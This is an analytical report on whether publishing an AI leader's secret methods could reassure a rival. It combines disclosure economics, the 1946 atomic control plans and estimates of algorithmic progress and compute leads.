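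Like Dye's investors, the rival doesn't know whether the leader has a second secret, because a leader with nothing left to publish looks the same as one that is holding something back. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show that this kind of uncertainty rules out full disclosure as an equilibrium under quite general conditions. What the sender withholds depends on its aims. A manager who only wants a high share price discloses moderately bad news and hides the worst. By analogy, a leader that only wants to look harmless would publish its lesser secrets and keep the most valuable one. A manager whose interests are closer to the investors' discloses the worst news but withholds some of the moderately bad news. Similarly, a leader that fears an AI race as much as its rival does might publish its largest secrets and keep a few smaller ones.

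Someone who publishes one finding may still be withholding another. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, study a manager who may learn up to two pieces of news over two periods. After he discloses one, investors cannot tell whether he has the other. If only managers with a single piece of news ever disclosed just one, investors would treat a single disclosure as proof that the manager had no other news, and managers with a bad second piece would hide it by disclosing only the first. If only managers with two pieces did so, a single disclosure would reveal that they were hiding something, and they would have to disclose both. So both kinds of manager must sometimes disclose just one.

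Surprisingly, investors in their model value the company more highly if its single disclosure comes in the second period rather than the first. A late disclosure rules out some of the cases in which the manager is hiding a second piece of news. If that news were middling and he had known it from the start, before he learned the news he disclosed, he would have released it in the first period. This result depends on the details of a stock-market model and probably has little bearing on AI labs, but it is a reason not to treat a prompt release as evidence of a complete one.

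The comparison with sellers and managers probably makes AI disclosure look easier than it is. In the models of Grossman, Milgrom and Dye, the act of disclosing does not itself hurt the seller or manager. In a 1985 paper, Dye deliberately considers news whose release would not change the company's future earnings. But a leader that publishes a method loses the advantage the method gave it, so it has a reason to stay silent even if silence makes the rival suspicious.

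Tougher penalties for concealment don't automatically lead to more disclosure. Dye analyses a seller who has to pay damages to buyers if an investigator finds that he withheld information. As the damages or the chance of getting caught go up, the seller discloses less often, presumably because buyers who expect compensation are willing to pay more to a silent seller. A penalty that the leader paid to someone other than the rival might not have this effect.

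### How far suspicion can fall

The rival can still learn something from the leader's silence. Suppose the leader has published one method, and the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the leader has a second secret method and a 60% chance that it would disclose that method if it had one. If no second disclosure appears, the rival should lower its estimate that the leader has a second method from 50% to about 29%.

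Out of 100 such situations, the leader has a second secret in 50 and discloses it in 30 of those. That leaves 20 silent leaders with a second secret and 50 silent leaders without one. If the leader stays silent, the rival should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that a second secret exists from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%.

The rival then replicates the published method. Suppose that if the leader has a second secret, there is a 50% chance that the replication exposes a gap, for example because the copy performs worse than the leader's own model on the same compute. Of the 20 leaders with a second secret, 10 would pass this test, as would all 50 without one. If the replication finds no gap, the probability that the leader has a second secret therefore falls to 10/60, or about 17%.

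In general, if *d* is the chance that a leader with a second secret would disclose it and *c* is the chance that a replication would expose it,

odds after = odds before × (1 − d) × (1 − c)

The odds reach zero only if *d* or *c* is exactly 1, that is, if a leader with a secret would certainly disclose it or the test would certainly find it. If the rival starts out certain that a second secret exists, silence will never reassure it. Grossman's buyers, who know that the seller has counted his apples, are in this position.

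The result depends heavily on *d*, which the rival has to guess:

| Chance that a leader with a second secret would disclose it | Suspicion after silence | Suspicion after a replication finds no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 31% |
| 60% | 29% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% | 2% |

The leader can influence the rival's estimate of *d*. If silence easily reassures the rival, a leader with a secret has less reason to disclose it, so the rival should estimate a lower *d*. A value of 95% would be hard to justify for a secret worth a lot of money or military advantage.

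More replications would help less than the formula implies. If each one had an independent 50% chance of exposing a gap, six would bring suspicion in the original example below 1%. But if one team misses a trick because it leaves no trace, the next five teams will probably miss it too. For a secret unrelated to the published method, *c* may be close to zero however often the rival repeats the test.

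The 17% also refers to only one possible secret, while a large AI company may have many. If there were ten possible secrets, each with an independent 17% chance of existing, the chance that the leader still had at least one would be about 84%. The rival might accept this if the remaining secrets were likely to be small. But a leader that mainly wants to look harmless has the most reason to hold back its best secret.

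## How did the atomic plans of 1946 stage the release of secrets?

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government proposed to give up that monopoly in stages. Five consultants to the State Department, including their chairman David Lilienthal and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the first version of the plan for a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-in-command. Their Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and own every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could still do less dangerous work themselves. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, a new negotiating body of twelve countries. He kept the Authority but added punishments for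 violators that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and the UN General Assembly suspended the negotiations in November 1949.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) expected the American atomic monopoly to end whatever the government did. They noted that competent scientists throughout the world already knew the main findings behind the bomb, and they thought the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. An agreement on international control would probably end the monopoly sooner, because an international Authority could not control atomic energy without American knowledge. The government therefore had to decide which secrets to release, when, and to whom.

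### Separate schedules for knowledge and plants

The consultants wrote almost nothing about the transition in their first draft. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, three members of Acheson's committee argued for stages. They were the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project. Bush worried that giving up the American monopoly in one step would make the Soviets the stronger side, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of whether other countries were cooperating, with no second stage if it revealed bad faith.

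The consultants worried that a schedule would signal distrust of other countries and make the plan look like an American imposition. They wrote one anyway, because they expected somebody else to write one if they refused.

In the section they added to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), the consultants divided the American atomic monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The facilities included the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced bomb material, the stocks of bombs and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. Handing these over, or building equivalents in other countries, would take years, and negotiators could schedule each step. Theoretical knowledge could spread much faster, since a scientist could pass it on in a conversation or a note.

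Theory would help a rival rule out approaches that did not work, settle some features of the design, and work on several steps at once. The consultants declined to say how much time this would save, because they did not know how far any rival had got. They thought it might be nothing significant, or it might be a year or so. They were more confident that other countries would still lack the practical skill the Americans had gained by making bombs, and would need a major programme lasting many years.

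In the letter accompanying the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) wrote that the first round of disclosures might save as much as a year for a country with enough industry, scientists and raw materials to build atomic weapons within five years. He seriously doubted that any country other than Britain or Canada could work that fast, and he thought the disclosures would make no appreciable difference to a much slower programme.

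Access to a plant would matter more. Baruch (1946) estimated in *The Baruch Plan* that another country might need several years to produce a bomb from scratch. But once the basic information was generally known and the Authority had built plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Acheson's and Baruch's estimates rest on different assumptions, but both suggest that theory alone would save a rival much less time than theory plus a working plant.

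The United States could therefore release some theory early and give up fairly little while it kept its plants. It also had to release some early, because delegates could not negotiate about a technology they did not understand. Later, the Authority would need to learn about each activity early enough to plan and do its own research before taking it over. These needs fixed only part of the order, and the consultants left the rest to negotiation, including when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson stressed that the plan did not require the country to stop when its government proposed the plan or when the Authority began work.

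### Four points of disclosure

Acheson's letter listed four points at which the United States would release information, although he expected further study might suggest others. In the 1946 plans, "know-how" meant practical skill as opposed to scientific theory, which is narrower than its meaning in the AI debate.

| Point in the plan | Information released | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| The UN and national legislatures discuss the plan | What they need to judge whether it would work | Delegates and legislators |
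| Governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge | The Authority |
| The Authority is ready to take over industrial production | Technology and know-how for production | The Authority |
| The Authority is ready to take over research on explosives | How to build the bomb | The Authority |

Control of physical things would follow a similar order, from raw materials to industrial production to explosives. The consultants insisted that raw materials come first because the Authority could not do the rest of its job until it knew where the uranium was and who was mining it.

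The schedule depended more on the Authority's progress than on the calendar. If the Authority fell behind, the United States could keep the later secrets for longer. But the consultants also wanted the schedule to hold the United States to a minimum rate of disclosure. Once countries had agreed on the stages, the United States would have to supply whatever the Authority needed at each one. The consultants warned that if the Americans released information too cautiously, the Authority might never start working. Other countries would have obligations too. For example, when the Authority took control of raw materials, every participant would have to share what it knew about them.

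The consultants expected this process to end the monopoly on knowledge. Once the plan was in full operation, they wrote, "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy."

### What the first release would have contained

The consultants could draw on earlier work in deciding which secrets were safe to release. In December 1945 a committee of seven scientists, including the wartime heads of all the project's major laboratories, had prepared a report on declassification for the Manhattan District, the army organisation that built the bomb. Oppenheimer was on this committee too. Its task was to work out which information the United States should make public if there were no international control.

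The committee sorted the secrets into three classes:

- **Class One** was for immediate release. It covered a large body of scientific facts and technical information that was useful in many fields and not critical to weapons.
- **Class Two** was for eventual release. It included critical items of basic theory. The committee believed that releasing them would improve American security in the long run, presumably because secrecy was holding back American scientists as well.
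- **Class Three** was to stay secret unless there was effective international control. It covered the manufacture of weapons and the design and operation of production plants.

The consultants compared these classes with what UN delegates would need to know. Many of the necessary facts were already public, and many others were in Class One. The rest were in Class Two and made up about a third of its items. The first stage required nothing from Class Three.

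This made the first stage easier to defend in Washington, since the government's own scientists already wanted to release everything in it eventually. For the same reason, it would have been weak evidence that the United States was giving anything up, because a rival could have replied that the Americans had no lasting interest in keeping those secrets. An AI developer could likewise start by publishing methods it expected competitors to discover soon.

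The consultants also said the first release had to tell delegates enough about the whole field for them to "recognize that no relevant or significant matters have been withheld". This was a demanding standard, because a delegate can only notice a gap if he knows what ought to be there. It covered only what mattered for the negotiations, since everyone understood that the Americans would not yet explain how to build a bomb. The consultants, Barnard and colleagues, acknowledged that for security reasons their own report could not include all the facts they had taken into account.

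The UN Commission's scientists came closest to applying the standard. In the summer of 1946 the Commission asked a committee with one scientist from each member country whether effective control of atomic energy was technically possible. The scientists had only published information, some from pre-war physics journals and the rest from material released after the bombing of Hiroshima, mainly the Smyth report, an official American account of the bomb project. The American delegation also supplied two volumes of scientific information, which the committee listed as useful summaries.

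The scientists could check, at least roughly, whether this information was accurate. Much of the newer material was incomplete and lacked the descriptions of experiments that scientific papers normally include. But it followed naturally from pre-war nuclear physics, so they saw no scientific reason to doubt that it was essentially correct.

They could not check in the same way whether anything was missing. In the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), they acknowledged that they could not logically rule out a major discovery that someone had kept secret. They argued only that a discovery big enough to undermine their conclusions was improbable on scientific grounds. The Soviet member voted for their findings with the reservation that the committee's information was "limited and incomplete", and that most of its conclusions were therefore hypothetical and conditional.

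The physicists had grounds for their confidence, because they could use a well-tested theory to judge what kinds of undisclosed discovery were likely. The Soviet member was also right that this was a judgement about probability and that the Americans had not released everything they knew. A rival trying to judge whether an AI company had published all its methods would have less to go on than the physicists did. There is no comparable theory of which training methods remain to be found, and an unpublished one need not contradict anything in the published papers.

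### Baruch's conditions and Gromyko's reply

Baruch had less freedom than the consultants to offer information. When President Truman chose him as negotiator, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm him without a hearing. According to Wu, Baruch had first pledged in writing that the United States would not sign a treaty or release secrets unless safeguards were in place.

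In his speech of 14 June, Baruch offered to release immediately only the information that delegates needed for a reasonable understanding of the American proposals. Further disclosures would depend on countries ratifying a treaty. Once the Authority existed, the United States would join other countries in giving it the information it needed for its work.

In another part of the speech, Baruch set stricter conditions for know-how. He proposed three steps once countries had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Bomb manufacture would stop, existing bombs would be disposed of under the treaty, and the Authority would have full information about the know-how for producing atomic energy. Acheson's letter had tied production know-how to the Authority's readiness to run the plants, with no mention of punishments. It is unclear whether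 Baruch meant to delay the release of know-how or only to name a point by which it would be complete. Wu reads Baruch's position on information as basically the same as the consultants'. The American delegation later submitted three memoranda, but the two that dealt with stages added little detail.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a different order. He wanted countries to begin with a convention that banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required them to destroy their stocks within three months, when only the United States had any. Countries would then set up a system to supervise the ban. Gromyko also opposed any weakening of the veto in the Security Council.

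The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home that evening that Gromyko also wanted the Commission to set up two committees. One would consider how to prevent harmful uses of atomic energy, and the other would consider the exchange of scientific information, including technological processes, methods of industrial production, and the sources and locations of raw materials. In Acheson's sequence, industrial know-how came third, after countries had founded the Authority and it was ready to run plants. Gromyko put it on the agenda from the start. He proposed only that a committee discuss the exchange, not that countries disclose information immediately, but he did not make the discussion depend on any system of control.

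The Commission's first chairman, the Australian H. V. Evatt, suggested a compromise. Countries would share scientific information on nuclear processes and their peaceful uses by exchanging staff and "through open publication", taking care at each stage not to weaken the safeguards against misuse. This is the closest the 1946 proposals came to what this report considers for AI, giving up secret know-how by publishing it. But Evatt was writing about science for peaceful purposes, and he did not suggest publishing the design of the bomb.

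### The dispute over the order of steps

The American and Soviet positions differed most over when the United States would give up its bombs. Under the American plan, it would do so after control was working. The majority of the Commission agreed, holding that countries should eliminate atomic weapons at the stage when the safeguards in operation clearly provided security for everyone, but they did not define that stage further.

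At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), Gromyko complained that this postponed the ban indefinitely. Countries would first have to design and set up a whole system of international control, which would take time even if the work went smoothly, and the United States would keep its monopoly until they finished. He said eight months had already been lost. He saw no reason countries could not sign the ban first and continue to work on control afterwards.

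The American government feared the opposite outcome, that the United States would destroy its bombs, no agreement on control would follow, and it would have received nothing it could verify in return. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. In October Baruch asked publicly why America alone should have to disarm as a gesture of goodwill. Wu notes that the Soviet Union itself recognised that an agreement on control might never follow the ban.

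The two sides could not agree on what destroying a bomb meant. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment calling for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons. The American delegate replied that the real danger was the nuclear fuel inside, which a country could take out and use again. The Soviet side accepted that countries should keep the fuel for peaceful uses, but would not discuss control of the fuel separately from the destruction of the weapons. Without that control, a government could comply with the ban and still rebuild its bombs.

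Any plan with stages needs someone to decide when each stage is over. The UN Atomic Energy Commission recommended that it make this decision itself, as the treaty prescribed. It decided by majority vote, and it had approved its first report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet government could therefore expect to lose a vote on whether the next American disclosure was due. If the United States had decided to delay a disclosure, the other members might have agreed that it was not yet due.

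Staging lets the leader admit to holding something back, which a single release that claims to be complete does not. The Americans told the Soviet delegates that they were keeping secrets about bomb design, so the delegates did not have to guess. At the last stage, however, the leader has to say that nothing remains, and the rival has no way to check this, just as with a single release.

The sequence also leaves the most valuable secret until last, which protects the leader if the agreement collapses. But for most of the transition, the rival has received only the least important information and must trust the leader not to stop before the end.

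### What the Soviet Union wanted and already knew

The failure of the Baruch Plan is weak evidence that staged disclosure does not work, because the Soviet government was probably not waiting for reassurance. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. He also wanted to prevent the United States from gaining any political benefit from its monopoly. Soviet diplomats therefore had good reason to criticise the American plan while presenting a reasonable-looking alternative, whether or not Stalin thought an agreement was possible or desirable.

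Cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, show how they managed this alternative. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it appeared to oppose all verification. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

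The Soviet Union also already had much of the information that the American schedule would release last. Acheson put the construction of the bomb at the very end of the sequence, but Klaus Fuchs had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence nine months before Acheson wrote his letter. He made no allowance for espionage in the letter. He estimated that disclosure might save a year, but he was referring to the first and least sensitive release, so his estimate does not measure what the spies had supplied.

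Stalin's programme produced a bomb in 1949, after about four years, although Acheson had seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could do it in five. Nobody can say how much of that speed came from espionage, but the episode shows a weakness in any schedule of disclosure. The leader orders its releases by what it believes the rival does not know. If spies have already supplied the most valuable secret, holding it back until last keeps it only from countries without spies, and the rival can still complain that the leader is withholding it.

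If the United States had completed every stage, the Soviet Union might have learned little that it didn't already know, but it could have checked the official disclosures against its spies' reports to decide whether to be reassured. A rival with good intelligence can therefore test a disclosure better than an outsider that doesn't spy, but only for the secrets its spies have found.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

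The 1946 plans called for releasing information so that delegates could negotiate and the Authority could do its job, not to prove that the United States had given something up. The plans treated the help this might give a rival as unavoidable and sought to limit it. Baruch did say that a country about to relinquish its weapons "must have more than words to reassure it", but he was asking for guarantees for the leader, whereas in the argument for publishing AI methods the rival needs them.

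The consultants did recognise that secrecy made countries afraid of one another. The UN Commission went further in its third report, in 1948, declaring that only cooperative development and the complete dissemination of information could "remove fears and suspicion that nations are conducting secret activities". This is close to the idea that openness can reassure a rival. But under the Commission's plan, the Authority would also take over the dangerous work from national governments, and its inspectors would look for hidden mines and plants. A leader that published its AI methods and kept working on its own would offer much less reassurance.

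The plans also differed from publication in who would receive the secrets. The first release would go to delegates and legislatures, so it would in effect be public, but later ones would go to the Authority. Outsiders can't observe a handover as they can a publication, so a rival would have to rely on the Authority's staff to learn what had arrived. Modern proposals for limited disclosure to an inspectorate have the same difficulty. The consultants expected atomic knowledge to become widespread in the end, but Baruch wanted the Authority to have the exclusive right to research atomic explosives. He did not say whether it would pass on what it learned about bomb design.

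Perhaps the biggest difference from relinquishment is that the United States would have kept its plants and bombs while it released information. The consultants used this to reassure American readers. If the agreement collapsed during the transition, they wrote, the United States would still be in a favourable position, which would "depend upon material things". The same sentence could worry a Soviet reader, since the Americans were offering theory while they kept the ability to make more bombs. An AI leader would leave its rival with a similar worry if it published its methods but kept a large lead in compute, the nearest present-day counterpart to the plants.

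The 1946 schedule would also be too slow for AI. The consultants expected the plan to take years to come into full operation, and a bomb design would still be valuable at the end of that time. AI methods lose their value much faster. RAND reports that the compute needed for a given result has historically halved every eight months. If that continued, the best methods after five years would need about 1/180 as much compute as the best methods at the start. A leader that saved its most valuable secret for the end of a five-year schedule would be releasing a method it had long since replaced.

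## How far would publication bring a rival level?

A rival that learned all the leader's methods would still have to run them on its own chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe algorithmic insights as "force multipliers" for compute and data. If a company with 1,000 chips and a company with 100,000 chips both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, each can do twice as much as before, but the second can still do a hundred times as much as the first.

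Researchers combine the two things in a quantity called effective compute. It is physical compute, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it, *A*. The leader's advantage over the rival is then

lead = (A of leader / A of rival) × (C of leader / C of rival)

Complete publication would at best reduce the first ratio to 1 and would leave the second unchanged. How much closer the rival gets therefore depends on how much of the lead comes from methods and how much of a method's value the rival can get by reading about it.

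### How much of a lead comes from methods

The best evidence on this is the "secret sauce" study by Mertens and colleagues. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then estimated how far different factors explained the scores:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log(c) + δ + ν + ε

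Here *y* is a model's score and *c* is its training compute. The term *δ* depends only on when the model came out, so it captures progress that the whole field shared. The term *ν*, the secret sauce, depends only on which company made the model. The remainder, *ε*, is particular to the model. The left-hand side converts scores to log-odds, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as a bigger step than a rise from 50% to 55%.

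Ten times as much compute raised the log-odds by 0.79, so a company's effect can be expressed as an amount of compute. By this measure, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently.

Across all the models, compute explained 32% of the differences in scores, company effects explained 14–18%, and almost half were specific to individual models. The companies' share rose to 34% in some subsets of the data. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

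By contrast, Mertens and colleagues put compute's share of performance at 80–90% for frontier models in general. It was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of their period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model at the end. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, and that increase alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose.

The 80–90% figure mostly reflects how much compute grew over time, so it does not show that secrets hardly matter at the frontier or that publishing them would hardly help a rival. At any given time, a leader does not have 5,000 times as much compute as its closest rival. If it has ten times as much, and its methods are five times as efficient, the methods are a large part of the lead.

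The study also estimated company effects of 0.81 for OpenAI and 0.28 for DeepSeek, which implies that OpenAI's models were about 4.6 times as compute-efficient. However, the standard error on OpenAI's figure was 0.69, too large to reliably distinguish OpenAI from a small developer. A fivefold advantage in methods is plausible, but nobody has established it.

The company effect also differs somewhat from secret know-how. Mertens and colleagues include in it good datasets, engineering skill and access to strong "teacher" models for distillation, all of which a company could keep even if it published all its methods. But the effect is fixed over the whole period, so a trick that a company discovered in 2024 and used in one model would count as specific to that model, not to the company. The study could therefore overstate or understate what publication would transfer.

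The study is also limited by its data, which end in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models because it had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. With ten of these models added as a check, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor. The compute figures for many large proprietary models are outsiders' estimates, but leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern. The study also relies mainly on one benchmark, MMLU-Pro. On a test of difficult mathematics problems, compute explained 73–75% of frontier performance, and the spread within companies was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. Secret methods may therefore matter more in some fields than the MMLU-Pro results suggest.

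### How fast methods improve

Converting a lead in effective compute into a lead in months requires knowing how fast effective compute grows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues multiply their threefold yearly gain from better methods by the roughly fivefold yearly growth in the training compute of leading models, which gives growth in effective compute of about 15-fold a year.

The research group Epoch AI still reported the fivefold figure in its *Trends in AI* dashboard in November 2026. The threefold figure comes from language models of 2012 to 2023, before reasoning models existed.

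More recent estimates differ from it and from one another. The newest, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), combines four studies to estimate about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. It gives half the weight to a study of how quickly the price of running open models fell, after adjusting for better hardware. The other half goes to three studies of training that use older data, from roughly the decade starting in 2012. One of these is the source of RAND's threefold figure.

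Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold, including improvements made after a model's main training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year. The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. This estimate measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, which is close to what matters to a rival trying to catch up.

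Part of the disagreement comes from poor data. Most of these studies rely on models' scores and the compute used to reach them, but companies often keep the compute figures secret. Epoch AI gives the example of two models released a month apart, one of which matched the other with about a fifth of the compute. Taken as a monthly trend, this would mean that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, each year.

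Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain these studies measure comes from better training data, not better algorithms. In an early example of distillation, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Microsoft's Phi models, which learned partly from text written by other models, are a more recent example and may be why Microsoft did so well in the Mertens study. A leader could describe how it made such data, but a rival without the data or the teacher model would still have to produce its own data.

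### The lead in months

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as its rival and methods that are five times as efficient. Its effective compute is then 50 times its rival's. A tenfold gap in compute is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

If the rival's effective compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it reaches the leader's present level after

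months behind = 12 × ln(lead) / ln(g)

If growth is 15-fold per year, a 50-fold lead amounts to about 17 months. Full publication would cut the lead to tenfold, or about 10 months. If skills that the leader's staff cannot write down keep it 1.5 times as efficient as its rival, the remaining lead is 15-fold, or one year.

The next table repeats the calculation for other estimates of how fast methods improve, keeping compute growth at fivefold a year.

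| Yearly improvement in methods | Months behind before publication | After full publication | If a 1.5-fold skill edge remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 19 | 11 | 13 |
| 3-fold (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | 17 | 10 | 12 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 8 | 5 | 6 |

Publication closes ln(5)/ln(50), or 41%, of the gap in every row, although the number of months depends heavily on the growth rate. The share depends on the balance between the leader's advantages in methods and hardware. If the leader had only twice as much compute and the same fivefold advantage in methods, publication would close 70% of the gap. If it had 100 times as much compute, publication would close 26%. Publication therefore helps a rival most when the rival already has nearly as many chips as the leader.

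The rival would regain these months only after training a new model. Epoch AI points out that even a company that instantly understood a competitor's innovations would have to start a new training run, which might take three months, while the competitor kept advancing. In the example, the rival's best model would stay about 17 months behind until the new run finished.

How much a rival gains also depends on whether it adopts the leader's whole recipe or only parts of it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much compute several well-known improvements to language models saved individually. Multiplied together, these savings implied that a model with all the improvements would need 21.7 times less compute than an older design, but it actually needed 7.9 times less. Improvements can overlap, so a rival that added a few published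 methods to its own system would probably gain less than the leader's figures suggest.

### Methods that need many chips

The calculation assumes that a method multiplies everyone's compute by the same amount. Gundlach and colleagues found that this is wrong for some of the most important methods. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

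They then extrapolated to the scale of models in 2023. They estimated that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together accounted for 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in logarithms. Both changes help more at larger scales. Most other improvements, such as later refinements to the transformer, saved a small proportion of compute that was about the same at every scale they tested. They infer that algorithmic progress has benefited companies with a lot of compute more than smaller ones.

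If the leader's secrets are of this kind, a rival with fewer chips would gain less from their publication than the example implies. Suppose that a secret method is worth a factor of five at the leader's scale but only two at the rival's. Publishing it would reduce the 50-fold lead to 25-fold instead of 10-fold. At the 15-fold growth rate, the rival would be about 14 months behind, compared with 10 months in the original example.

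*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress so far has mostly favoured large scales. Epoch AI is more cautious, because the experiments were tiny by today's standards and the conclusions extrapolate from them by about five orders of magnitude. It is also hard to know whether today's secrets are more like the transformer or the many small refinements. If they are mostly refinements, a rival could use them about as well as the leader.

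Compute also helps a company find new methods. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI, partly because a technique that works in a small test may fail in a large one. A leader with ten times as many chips as its rival can run more of these tests, so it could replace its published secrets faster than the rival could find new ones, even if its researchers were no better.

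AI systems that do research could make this advantage larger. In Tadepalli's model of automated research, the supply of AI research labour is the compute available to run AI systems multiplied by how efficiently they use it. If publication made a rival equally efficient, a leader with ten times the rival's compute for running AI systems could still run the equivalent of ten times as many automated researchers. The leader would probably still pull ahead, but it would not make discoveries ten times as fast, because some of these researchers would duplicate one another's work and some tasks would still need people.

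### What the lag of open models shows

The time outsiders take to match the leading companies gives another estimate of how long secrets last. Epoch AI compared closed models with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. From January 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average on Epoch's index of general capability. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

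Open-weight developers usually have less compute than the leaders, so part of their four-month lag comes from hardware. They also don't necessarily publish all their methods, as the attempts to copy R1 showed. The lag therefore doesn't measure how long a secret lasts, and four months might not be the most that publication could bring a rival forward.

The lag is also surprisingly short. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, four months is a lead of only about 2.5-fold. The hardware gap alone would suggest a larger lead, even without any secret methods.

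The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index and GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If methods improve threefold a year, six months of progress would explain only about a 1.7-fold difference in compute.

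Distillation may explain much of the rest. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on answers from its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities several-fold. A company that catches up this way copies what the leader's model can do without learning how the leader built it. The leader's method stays secret but no longer gives it much of an advantage in that generation of models.

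Distillation helps a rival approach an existing model that it can query, but it doesn't help much in going beyond that model. A leader can also prevent distillation of its best model by keeping that model to itself. Publishing the methods behind the model would help a rival with its next model as well. A rival that already distils successfully might therefore improve little immediately after publication and more when it trained its next generation of models.

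Benchmarks may also make open models look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. The public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. The lag also varies with the task, and in October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

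The four-month lag could be shorter or longer than the time a secret lasts. Distillation shortens the lag without revealing the secret, and a shortage of chips lengthens it even when the rival has nothing left to learn. Both effects are hard to correct for.

### How well written methods transfer skill

The 1.5-fold skill edge in the worked example is an assumption. No one seems to have measured how much efficiency an AI company would lose if it had only another company's documents and code to work from.

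The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a rival could still lack much of the know-how after publication. Britain's Los Alamos veterans took a long time to build a bomb, and Acheson expected the first American disclosures to save little time. But much of the missing skill in those cases was in handling physical materials.

Rivals sometimes help each other directly. *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. They shared a reason to cooperate, since an accidental or unauthorised detonation could endanger both. When experts cooperate, the recipients can ask questions and find out what the instructions left out. Publication doesn't give them that chance. A leader that only wanted to end its exclusivity could release everything it had written and decline to explain any of it.

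AI engineers have often managed without such help. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other companies had their own within months. Epoch AI cites both cases as evidence that innovations spread quickly despite limited public information. If outsiders can do this from hints, they should be able to do it faster with the complete code, the training settings and a record of failed experiments.

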